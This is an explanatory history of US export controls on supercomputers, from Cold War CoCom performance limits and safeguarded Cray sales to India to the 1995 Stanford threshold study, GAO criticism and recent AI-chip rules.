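# US export controls on supercomputers, from Cold War performance limits to blacklisted Chinese computing centres

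## What was controlled, and the three ways to control it

US export controls on supercomputers require sellers to get the federal government's permission before sending certain fast computers abroad. They grew out of the embargo that the United States and its allies ran against communist countries from 1949. For most of their history, an export needed a licence if the computer's speed was above a stated level, called the performance threshold. Since 2015 the government has also restricted sales to named Chinese supercomputing centres, and since 2022 it has set performance limits for the chips that run artificial intelligence.

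An export licence authorises a particular sale to a particular recipient, often with conditions on how the recipient may use the goods. Most goods do not need a licence. Others qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying if it certifies on the shipping documents that the sale meets published criteria. An exporter who ships goods without a required licence risks criminal and administrative penalties.

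### Supercomputers and operations per second

The word "supercomputer" has never had a fixed technical meaning. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) collects several definitions, all relative to the date. For instance, one describes a general-purpose machine faster than its commercial competitors, and another a machine that performs scientific calculations as fast as the technology of its day allows. Officials tended to write "high-performance computer" instead, and they defined it numerically for legal purposes.

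That number counts operations per second, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. From 1991 to 2006 the legal unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The figure is theoretical because it comes from a formula applied to the machine's design, and real programs run slower. The Commerce Department's threshold in 1992 was 195 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

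Predicting the airflow around a wing can take trillions of operations. An engineer divides the space around the wing into small cubes, and the computer calculates the pressure and speed of the air in each cube, instant by instant. With 100 cubes along each side, there are a million cubes. If each cube takes about 1,000 operations per instant and the simulation covers 10,000 instants, the job takes ten trillion operations, or about fourteen hours on a 195-MTOPS machine running at its full theoretical speed. Halving the width of the cubes multiplies their number by eight, and the instants usually have to be twice as close together too, so the job takes sixteen times as long, or nine to ten days.

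Designers made computers faster in several ways. The early scientific machines of the 1950s and 1960s carried out one operation for each instruction. Later supercomputers could apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers, which is called vector processing. By the 1990s commercial users were commonly dividing a problem among many processors, usually in a cluster of ordinary computers linked by a network. The older kind of supercomputer was much easier for export officials to monitor than clusters were. Johnston notes that manufacturers built few of them, and that the machines were large and needed the maker's support for years, so a buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret.

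### The uses that worried governments

Supercomputers are dual-use items, meaning they have both military uses and civilian ones, such as forecasting weather and helping to design cars. The US controlled their export because of a few military uses.

- Nuclear weapon simulation: a designer who can compute how shock waves and heat move through a warhead in millionths of a second can test changes without setting off a bomb.
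- Code-breaking: searching for the key to an enciphered message means repeating the same trial an enormous number of times.
- Submarine detection: picking out a quiet submarine means comparing the signals of many underwater microphones as they arrive, and in shallow water echoes from the seabed and the surface complicate the sum.
- Aircraft design: turbulence around an airframe, and the way radar waves scatter off it, both require calculation over very many small cells like those in the example above.
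- Missile design: engineers face the same airflow problem at much higher speeds, along with the burning of fuel inside the motor.

Computing demands differ widely by application. The Stanford researchers Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart estimated that some strike-aircraft design needs 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, nuclear blast simulation roughly 10,000 to 21,000, and signal processing for the most elaborate towed underwater microphones more than 120,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce these estimates.

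Nuclear simulation caused the most alarm, although a fast computer alone does not give a country a bomb, or even a reliable simulation of one. American scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and simulation programs depend on data from real explosions, which the few countries that have it guard closely. The worry was therefore greatest about states that had already tested, above all Russia and China. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that such a state could use more computing power to reduce the number of tests it needed, and so hide its progress.

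### Specification, user and end use

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its opening guide, *Steps for Using the EAR*, tells exporters to establish five facts about a sale: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Most of the history of computer controls concerns how much weight the government gave to the item, the recipient and the purpose.

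A specification-based control depends on what the product can do, whoever buys it. Performance thresholds are of this kind, though the government has usually set different thresholds for different groups of countries. A user-based control depends on who receives or controls the product. The best-known example is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. An end-use control depends on what the product will be used for. For example, according to BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls*, an exporter who knows that an item will help to make chemical or biological weapons needs a licence to send it to any destination. Controls on users and end uses can apply to goods so ordinary that no technical specification covers them.

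In a hypothetical sale, an American company has an order for a 5,000-MTOPS computer from a river research institute. The threshold for the institute's country is 7,000 MTOPS. The institute's director writes that the institute will use the computer to forecast floods.

Under a specification-based control, the company compares the computer's 5,000 MTOPS with the 7,000-MTOPS limit and ships it. If the institute had ordered an 8,000-MTOPS model, the company would have had to apply for a licence, even though the institute's work on floods is harmless. The company can use its own data sheet to tell whether it needs a licence, without knowing anything about the institute.

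Under a user-based control, the speed of the machine may not matter. The company checks whether the institute is on the government's list. If it is, even a much slower computer may need a licence. If it is not, the sale goes ahead, even if a weapons laboratory owns the institute and officials have not noticed. The company relies on officials to have found the right organisations and on the customer to have given its real name.

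An end-use control leaves the company to work out how the computer will be used after delivery. If the institute's engineers ask whether it can model warheads re-entering the atmosphere, the company has reason to know of a weapons use and must apply for a licence. If the engineers don't mention this and nothing else looks suspicious, the company ships the computer. The institute might also use the computer to forecast floods for a year and then lend it to someone else, which probably only a later inspection would catch.

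Actual regulations have often combined these tests. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four computer tiers. For Tier 3, which included China, Russia and India, it required a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer or the purpose was military or connected with weapons of mass destruction, and above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone. The hypothetical 5,000-MTOPS machine would have fallen between these limits, so whether it needed a licence would have depended on what the seller knew or believed about the customer. More recently, supercomputers have themselves become a controlled end use. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) lists them alongside advanced chip-making, so a component can need a licence because of the machine it will go into.

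### Who decides in Washington

The Commerce Department licenses dual-use exports through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was called the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) until 2002. The departments of Defense, State, and Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, also take part in the decision. An executive order in the Federal Register (1995) gave each of them authority to review any licence application that Commerce receives.

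GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a study by Congress's audit office, describes the current procedure for license applications. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a dispute process, and BIS records the outcome. BIS may also check on the customer abroad, either before it decides (a pre-license check) or after the goods have arrived (a post-shipment verification).

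GAO found that BIS did not give the other departments in this arrangement ready access to everything it held on an application. Officials from those departments said that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with standard terms. Staffing also affects how closely officials can study individual buyers. According to GAO, the side of BIS that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while enforcement grew from 171 to 247.

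Congress can overrule the departments by statute, as it did for computers in 1997, and the White House can also intervene. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026).

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

American export controls achieve little if a buyer can get the same machine from another country. For most of the Cold War, the United States therefore coordinated its controls with allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with the United States and six West European members. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan. It was not based on a treaty and had no power of enforcement. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of the 1979 study *Technology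 and East-West Trade*, its founders probably never put the agreement in writing.

CoCom's members kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with military potential, such as computers. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country needed an exception. The members' delegates met weekly to consider requests, and approval had to be unanimous. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, yet it was the source of 500 of the 1,035 exceptions approved in 1978. A possible reason, according to the study, is that computers were among the most frequent entries on the embargo list, and American firms were often the preferred supplier or the only one.

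Because CoCom required unanimity, any member government could block another's sale. The United States was the most likely to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006). The members gave up this veto after the Soviet Union collapsed. They agreed in November 1993 to disband CoCom, and in January 1994 they moved to "national discretion", which let each government decide on its own exports. They closed CoCom on 31 March 1994.

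Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took more than two years to set up. By its own account, governments agreed to establish it in December 1995 and settled its founding document in July 1996. The 33 members at that time included Russia, a target of the old embargo, but not China.

Wassenaar's members agree on common control lists, but each decides for itself which exports to license. A government that refuses to sell a sensitive dual-use item outside the group tells the other members, normally within 60 days. Another member may still make the sale, a practice known as undercutting, but it must report the sale. In 1999 the United States proposed a ban on undercutting, which Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked.

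The lost veto applied to sales, but additions to the common lists still need consensus. In 2025 Russia used that requirement to block several additions, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A growing number of states, and the European Union, responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own.

### The main dates

- 1950: CoCom begins to coordinate Western limits on exports to communist countries.
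- 1984: The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agree to coordinate sales to third countries.
- 1992: The Commerce Department requires a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS.
- 1993: The Clinton administration raises the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS.
- 1996: The four computer tiers take effect in the United States, and Wassenaar's control lists replace CoCom's.
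- 1997: American machines turn up in Russian and Chinese weapons-related institutes, and Congress orders advance notice and post-shipment checks for Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS.
- 2002: The Tier 3 threshold reaches 190,000 MTOPS.
- 2006: A new measure of speed, adjusted peak performance, replaces MTOPS.
- 2015–2021: The Commerce Department adds Chinese supercomputing centres to the Entity List in several rounds.
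- 2022: On 7 October the United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and of goods for supercomputers, a step that BIS (2023) justifies by China's military modernisation and surveillance.
- 2023: The government revises the chip limits and bases them on total processing performance.
- 2025: The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January, and in May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
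- 2026: From 19 November exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre, in any country, that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

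## Cold War limits and machines sold under guard

During the Cold War, a computer's speed determined how closely Western governments examined its sale to a communist country. They approved slow machines with little delay, required promises about how the buyer would use faster ones, and allowed sales of the fastest only if every CoCom member consented. When the United States agreed in the 1980s to sell a supercomputer to India, which was neither an ally nor a communist state, it also wanted control over who used the machine.

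### Speed ceilings and monthly visits

Officials measured speed by the processing data rate (PDR), in bits per second, whereas later rules used operations per second. A speed limit was also useful in diplomacy. By the 1970s West European governments wanted to sell computers to the East, and American technology was well ahead of theirs. According to the paper *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States kept Britain engaged in CoCom by letting it export its slower models while strictly controlling faster ones.

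Until early 1974, computers with a processing data rate (PDR) of up to 8 million bits per second could go to communist countries under a simplified procedure called "easy access". On 14 March 1974, President Nixon raised the limit to 32 million and renamed the procedure the "Special Administrative Exception", according to the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974). Officials were to review any faster machine case by case and allow only "demonstrably peaceful applications".

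An attachment to the memorandum, which survives in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), explains the procedure. The exporting government would submit the sale to CoCom, and approval would follow automatically after 28 days on three conditions:

- The government had to assure CoCom that the user and the purpose were acceptable.
- The seller had to visit the computer every month, or every quarter for less powerful models, and report on how the customer was using it.
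- The buyer had to sign a statement that promised peaceful use, gave a right of access to the site and undertook to report any significant change.

A Soviet institute with one of the faster permitted machines could expect monthly visits from the seller's staff, whose duties included checking that nobody had moved the computer.

In *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* (1974), Nixon kept the existing demands for information about who would use computers and for what, and extended them to China. A week later, he put China under the same computer rules as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He also kept tighter restrictions on know-how, such as the means to design and produce computers, than on finished machines.

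The government could waive these conditions when it had a diplomatic reason. In October 1976 the Ford administration approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China, although the terms did not meet the safeguards requirements. The Secretary of State considered the sale in the country's foreign policy interest. The Secretary of Defense accepted it subject to special conditions designed to detect and inhibit diversion to other uses. The administration stated that the approval set no precedent.

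Monthly visits also did not address the problem of computers that never reached their declared customer. According to background notes in the same CIA file, most diversions happened in Western Europe, after the goods had left the United States under a valid licence. More than half of the investigators' cases began with information from people in the trade, and the Commerce Department had no systematic way to uncover deliberate diversion.

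### The dispute over 48

CoCom's members agreed new computer rules in the summer of 1984, which took effect on 1 January 1985. Mann (1985), in *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, described controls that became stricter as computer speed rose. Each government could license sales of low-level computers, with a PDR of 5 to 15 million, at its own discretion and report them monthly. Sales of mainframes, the large central computers of the time, with a PDR between 28 and 48 million went to the other members for a 30-day review, with approval presumed if the buyer was suitable. At 48 million and above, all 15 members had to agree.

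American officials disagreed about what the level of 48 meant. The Defense Department called it a "red line", above which mainframes were in effect banned from the Soviet bloc. Commerce officials replied that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line during the negotiations. They called the level an informal threshold that "touches off intensified scrutiny".

Commerce seems to have had the better case on the rules, since a member could still propose a sale above 48 and the others could accept it. But the threshold would work as a ban if the Pentagon persuaded the US government to veto every such sale.

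Below 48, the arguments were mainly about the customer. Dan Hoydysh, a Commerce official, told Mann that it was unclear on what grounds a member could object to a sale in the 28-to-48 band, or whether an objection amounted to a veto. His colleague William Archey expected members to object by claiming that the buyer was really military. Archey said governments were not supposed to sell to military users even where they could license sales at their own discretion. He recalled cases from the previous year in which the United States had shown another member that a supposedly civilian buyer was military.

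Some of the new specifications were also hard to apply. How a computer was treated could depend on whether it was "ruggedized" (built for rough conditions) or "embedded" in other equipment, but Mann reported that officials had not settled what these words meant. American manufacturers feared that their own government would interpret them more strictly than European governments or Japan would.

### The arrangement with Japan

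Supercomputers had a separate regime. In March 1984 an interagency group in Washington decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made them. According to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers later declassified, officials thought it futile to keep supercomputers out of communist countries if those countries' scientists could run military programs on a Western machine elsewhere. Japan agreed that both governments would attach to foreign sales a clause denying access to nationals of any country under CoCom's embargo. The papers also mention West Germany as a partner and state that the regime's existence was not generally known and should stay classified.

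The arrangement depended on supercomputers being made by only a few companies, all American or Japanese, so that a buyer whom both governments refused had no other supplier. In the mid-1980s Cray Research and Control Data dominated the market, according to Miller (2012). A third American firm, Denelcor, had just begun to sell a new design, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC had recently entered from Japan.

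Officials could also keep count of the machines. The State Department papers give a world total of 109 American-made supercomputers outside the Defense Department, 65 of them in the United States. Johnston judges that the system was effective until the mid-to-late 1980s, while a supercomputer was still hard to acquire and run in secret. The seller probably had some hold over the buyer as well, since a customer who broke the conditions risked losing the maker's engineers, who kept the machine running.

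The most obvious gap was inside the United States, where, according to the State Department papers, scientists from embargoed countries had already spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to keep such visitors away from its machines, but Washington had no equivalent policy. At a meeting in August 1985, most agencies supported a complete ban on access to government-owned supercomputers. The Energy Department and the White House science office withheld support, saying nobody had briefed them on the threat. Officials decided to consult universities before settling the rules for academic machines.

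Johnston reports that American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly, which let Japanese companies sell where American ones could not. The evidence is mixed. The visa refusals suggest that Japan took the arrangement seriously, and the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* called Japan's rules as strict as America's. The manufacturers had a commercial reason to complain, and the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned for tight controls, had a reason to defend the arrangement.

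Accounts also differ on what the two countries had promised about buyers outside the communist bloc. Gary Milhollin, the Wisconsin Project's director, wrote in The Washington Post (1990) that they had agreed not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If so, they did not treat the ban as absolute, because in 1987 the United States approved a sale to India, which had rejected the treaty. When the two governments renewed their understanding in June 1991, the White House (1991) described strict safeguards for such countries, consultation before each export, and denial in some cases.

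### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the summer monsoon, on which most of its farming depended. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, a supercomputer could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful machines took more than 150 hours, by which time more than six of the ten days would have passed.

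American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They also worried about India itself, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. After about a year of deadlock over safeguards, the two sides reached a tentative agreement in December 1986. Its details were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be free to make surprise inspections. India had objected to both as infringements of its sovereignty.

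President Reagan accepted the safeguards in a letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, which the US ambassador delivered on 25 March 1987 (National Security Archive, 1987). Two days later Reuters reported that the machine on offer was less powerful than the one India had sought for more than two years. Indian officials were dismayed. N. Seshagiri, the head of the government's computer development, had already said that India would not take old technology out of America's "garbage pit".

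India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, but Washington would release only the single-processor XMP-14. Gandhi accepted in an October 1987 letter, also held by the National Security Archive (1987), and said he hoped for a quick upgrade. The two governments signed agreements that month for a $20 million sale, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Until then Cray had sold that model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company.

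The cut in specification was smaller than it sounds. The minister Natwar Singh told India's upper house in a written answer that the two models contained the same technology and identical processors (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987). A program that made perfect use of both processors in the larger machine would have taken about twice as long on the smaller one. That would slow weapons design but not stop it, so the United States had to rely on the safeguards to prevent military use.

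The Cray went to the NCMRWF, India's centre for medium-range weather forecasting, which dedicated it on 25 March 1989, exactly two years after the ambassador delivered Reagan's letter and at least four years after India first tried to buy one. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine stayed under "direct US security" until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. This sounds stricter than the terms reported in 1986, though Americans could have guarded the computer without operating it.

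*Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) cites a Times of India report of May 1992 about scientists who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and on surface-to-surface missiles. The guards turned them away. The United States would not let the aircraft's designers use the weather computer, even though Reagan's 1987 letter had offered India American technology for the same aircraft.

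Cray officials cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked. It is good evidence that an outsider could not get computer time just by asking. But these scientists had identified themselves and their purpose, so the episode is weak evidence of what an authorised user might have run without announcing it.

### The Cray that stayed in Wisconsin

India's other Cray purchase never went through. The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered an XMP for $10 million, and Cray built it around 1990. The Bush administration then argued for two years about how to ensure that the institute would not use it for nuclear weapons or missiles. India gave up in December 1992. In March 1993 Auerbach found the computer on the factory floor in Wisconsin, where Cray was using its internal components to test spare parts. By then its technology was eleven years old, and no other buyer wanted the computer.

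The customer probably made the difference, since a weather centre has one main job and the Bangalore institute was a research university. Milhollin wrote in The Washington Post that the institute was studying stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, both relevant to missiles. India had meanwhile paid for its own supercomputer, the PARAM. The dispute over safeguards ended Cray's sale as a refusal would have, but only after the company had built the machine.

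By then the Soviet Union, the embargo's original target, was receiving large American computers for a purpose Washington supported. In 1990 Control Data won approval to ship six Cyber 960 mainframes, worth $32 million, for monitoring nuclear power stations and preventing another accident like Chernobyl. According to Tech Monitor, the company believed they were the most powerful computers yet delivered to the Soviets. After they shipped, Tech Monitor reported that the US Export-Import Bank was providing $21 million in credits for the sale. Because the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, the approval relied heavily on the stated purpose.

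### What supervisors could see

*High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, explains that American rules for supervising a supercomputer abroad combined "hard" controls to prevent misuse with "soft" controls to detect it afterwards. Under the hard controls, operators had to keep restricted nationals out of the building, strictly control the issue of passwords, limit which applications could run, and leave the machine unconnected to networks or remote terminals. Under the soft controls, staff had to inspect the usage logs daily, look for attempts at unauthorised access, and record how each program behaved and how much of the processor it used.

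Those records could show who had used the machine, for how long, and with which program. They could not show what problem the program was solving, according to Goodman and colleagues, who included the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons centre.

Reading the program might not reveal missile work either. In The Washington Post, Milhollin cited Embraer, a Brazilian aircraft maker that also had missile interests and wanted American computing equipment. Embraer could legitimately calculate how air flows around a fuselage, and the calculations for a missile are basically the same. In the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, an American official made a similar point about a machine that Israeli scientists would be allowed to use to design aircraft. The official said that even an expert who suspected missile work could hardly prove it well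 enough to support a diplomatic protest.

Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM employee who later did this job in China, described it to The Next Platform. He was helping China's weather service run its IBM supercomputers when the company assigned him to police one of them, as a condition of the export licence. Every three months he sorted the logged jobs by user and application and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. He never saw anything suspicious, but he pointed out that nobody would give a weapons program an incriminating file name. His reports are therefore reasonable evidence that the machine was mostly used to forecast the weather, but weaker evidence that it was never used for anything else.

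Supervision might not detect misuse, but it could still discourage it. The State Department papers record an apparent consensus that scientists from embargoed countries were unlikely to do direct military work on a Western supercomputer if they believed someone was monitoring them. Even a low risk of being caught could deter them if they could do the work on a less powerful machine at home.

Misuse was also easier to spot at some sites than at others. A weather centre runs similar forecasting programs every day, so a large unfamiliar job should stand out. A university computer has many users who write their own programs, so unfamiliar jobs are normal. In the Israeli case, many people would be able to log on through a network. The official who opposed the sale called the safeguards "a fig leaf", while Cray argued that a weapons designer would not want to expose secret data on an open network.

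Buyers had to do much of the supervision. A later standard plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, requires security staff at the site to monitor around the clock, inspect programs and remove forbidden ones, and change passwords at unpredictable intervals. The customer must keep usage records for at least two years and admit American inspectors on short notice. The plan relies on the customer's staff to report their colleagues, which is a weakness if the institution itself wants to cheat.

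The expense made sense for sellers and the US government only on large sales. Embraer ordered two add-on processors worth $400,000. Milhollin calculated in The Washington Post that a few years of inspection visits would cost American taxpayers more than the profit on the sale.

Some buyers would not admit inspectors. In the 1990s Cray sought to sell a computer to a secret military site in Israel that was closed to American personnel. The interagency group that reviewed nuclear-related exports voted against the sale because the machine would go into what Cray described as "a black hole". The government then changed its definition of a supercomputer, so that a computer below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as one or needed a security plan. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that this change allowed the sale to go ahead with the site still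 closed.

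## When a performance threshold can be justified

When the US government let civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, it could cite a recent study that defended a limit near that level. A group of agencies chaired by the National Security Council had asked for an evaluation in early 1995, as Washington prepared for talks with Japan on their supercomputer arrangement. The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored the work. Three researchers from different institutions completed it in about three months for Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control. According to GAO, the study became a key element in the decision to relax computer controls in January 1996.

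Officials and manufacturers had argued about earlier limits with poor data and no agreed method. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete because computers of every kind were improving. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) proposed a test that officials could repeat every year as the machines changed.

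### Three premises

The authors argued that a performance threshold makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and without them nobody can solve these problems, or only in a badly degraded form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue such problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

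There is no reason to restrict sales unless the first two premises hold. A country gains little, for example, from designing an advanced fighter on a supercomputer if its factories cannot build the aircraft. If the third premise fails, restrictions may be desirable but will not work. The authors thought all three had held during the Cold War, when supercomputers were few and the main adversaries had large scientific establishments.

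### From the premises to a range

The third premise sets the lower bound on the threshold at the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern can get despite the controls, either by building it or by acquiring a Western machine that nobody can track. A lower threshold makes sellers apply for licences without denying anyone the computing power.

For years, engineers in Russia, China and India had made up for slow processors by combining many of them in one machine. By 1995 Western workstation companies were doing the same with faster processors, and their products had overtaken most, if not all, of the machines built in those three countries. The lower bound for a threshold therefore depended on Western computers whose export could no longer be controlled.

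The first premise sets the upper bound. For each military application, the authors looked for the slowest computer that could do the job usefully, which was often much slower than the one used. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A limit of 100 MTOPS would have kept a rival from buying the IBM mainframe but not from doing the same calculations.

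The upper bound on the threshold is the performance needed for the least demanding application that uncontrollable machines cannot yet handle. If the threshold is higher than that, a rival can buy a computer capable of running that application without a licence.

Both bounds move because uncontrollable computers get faster every year, while the computing power needed for a problem of fixed size tends to fall as programs improve. Once the lower bound passes the computing power an application needs, export controls can no longer deny that application, and the next most demanding one sets the new upper bound. If no application worth denying remains above the lower bound, no threshold is defensible. The same is true if uncontrollable computers become nearly as fast as the fastest in existence, because almost nothing is then left to control.

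In mid-1995 the authors put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. Above the mid-1995 bound they found two groups of applications. One started at about 7,000 MTOPS and included developing underwater acoustic sensors and processing radar images. The other started at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and, for a country with test data, simulating nuclear blasts.

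| Year | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next applications above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | Group starting at 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | Group starting at 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | Group starting at 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Individual applications, such as radar imaging aboard an unmanned aircraft at about 80,000 |

In 1995 a threshold of 6,000 MTOPS would have passed the test. A threshold of 3,000 would have been too low to enforce, and one of 8,000 would have allowed the export of computers suitable for the first group of applications. By 1997 a threshold of 6,000 would also have been too low.

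Within the range, the choice depended on how cautious the government wanted to be. A threshold near 4,200 would have covered everything that could be controlled, but it would have become outdated within months. The study found that raising it to 7,000 would release very few additional applications from control and keep the threshold workable through 1996. The higher threshold would not have helped manufacturers much at first, since they had sold only dozens of machines at about that level, each for millions of dollars. The study forecast that prices would fall below a million dollars within one to three years and that sales would grow as a result.

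### What made a computer uncontrollable

The authors treated controllability as a matter of degree. It depended on how much time, effort and money governments and companies would tolerate spending to track a machine. Several features raised that cost:

- Size: a small computer is easy to move and needs no special room, cooling system or power supply.
- Age: owners replace old machines and resell them, and the maker may lose track of where they go. One manufacturer estimated that customers removed half its systems within four years.
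- Ease of upgrading: a buyer can start with a small model and add processors. In 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a two-processor version of one computer and $1.2 million for the 18-processor version.
- Numbers sold: companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- Dealers: when a manufacturer sells through resellers, no single company follows the computer from the factory to the user.
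- Entry price: below about half a million dollars, many university and company departments can buy a machine from their own budgets, so the market is much larger.

The Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series set the 1995 lower bound. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly all the cabinets were. But they could not know how many processors each cabinet contained, because customers could add more without help, and on the Cray they could do so while the machine was running. Cold War officials had relied on visits by the maker's engineers as a safeguard, which was lost when customers could upgrade the machines themselves.

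The authors assumed that such a computer became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once many had been sold and a second-hand market had formed. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Manufacturers often made 70 to 90 percent of a workstation's lifetime sales in those two years, so the authors conceded that one year might be more realistic for some models. In that case, a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would have started to become obsolete in 1996. Clusters would have raised the bound further, but the authors gave them little weight because they performed poorly on many problems whose parts depend closely on one another.

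Some computers were still controllable. In June 1995, about 250 of the world's 500 most powerful installations were above the lower bound. The largest cost more than $10 million, numbered in the tens at most, and needed specialised parts or the maker's expertise to install and run.

### Whether any application was worth denying

The study weakened the two traditional reasons for controlling supercomputers. It rejected the belief that designing nuclear weapons took enormous computing power: "This is not and never was true." A personal computer was enough to design a basic weapon, and a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run fairly robust simulations. More advanced designs needed test data and at least 1,500 MTOPS, which was still well below the lower bound. The study also rejected cryptology as a basis for any threshold, because code-breakers could divide a search for a key among many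 ordinary machines.

They also compared the requirements of about 600 applications in weapons research, design and testing. Many needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The more demanding applications were mostly in military operations, where a computer has to process large amounts of data while events are still unfolding. Nearly all the operational uses they examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS.

Military weather forecasting could support a performance threshold, though the case for one was less compelling than it had been in the Cold War. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast with points 120 kilometres apart. American forces wanted points 45 kilometres apart, which took more than 10,000 MTOPS. An enemy with equally detailed forecasts could plan air operations and landings better, but civilian forecasters use the same basic methods. It was unclear whether such applications justified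 controls as strongly as nuclear weapons, code-breaking and submarine detection once had.

Their figures for minimum requirements were also uncertain. They asked American engineers to name the slowest computer they could work with, and admitted that the answers might be subjective, since most engineers already consider their current machine barely adequate. Scientists in countries with poor hardware might also have found methods that needed less computing power. Both errors would make the requirements look higher than they were, so machines that export controls could not restrict may already have been able to run some of the applications for which they set a minimum of 7,000 MTOPS.

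### Whether rivals could use the machines

The second premise received the least evidence. The study's sponsors had asked for an assessment of how well countries of concern could use high-performance computers for military purposes. The study compared selected countries' abilities in general terms and left the judgement to foreign-policy officials and intelligence agencies. GAO concluded in September 1998 that the study lacked the requested assessment. Goodman replied that the US government did not systematically collect the necessary information, and the study had recommended that it start doing so.

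At a hearing on the same day, GAO's Harold Johnson accepted this defence, saying that only the government could have provided the missing information (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). According to a companion GAO report, the Stanford follow-up that year repeated the complaint that the executive branch provided little information on which countries could use the machines for which military applications.

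GAO's more serious charge was that the government had relaxed the controls without doing its own threat assessment. The Defense Department replied that it had considered the risks, but according to Johnson, the analysis it cited concerned American uses of the computers. A former Pentagon official told GAO that the department had not done a threat assessment because nobody had assigned it one. Officials had instead sorted countries by six general criteria, including their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. The National Security Council refused to meet GAO, so a further analysis may have existed, but no agency provided one.

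The Energy Department completed a study of nuclear uses in June 1998, two and a half years after the relaxation. It supported the second premise for some countries. China's nuclear programme stood to gain the most from high-performance computers, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons that May, could now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia would gain less because it already had so much test experience, and a new nuclear state would need only personal computers.

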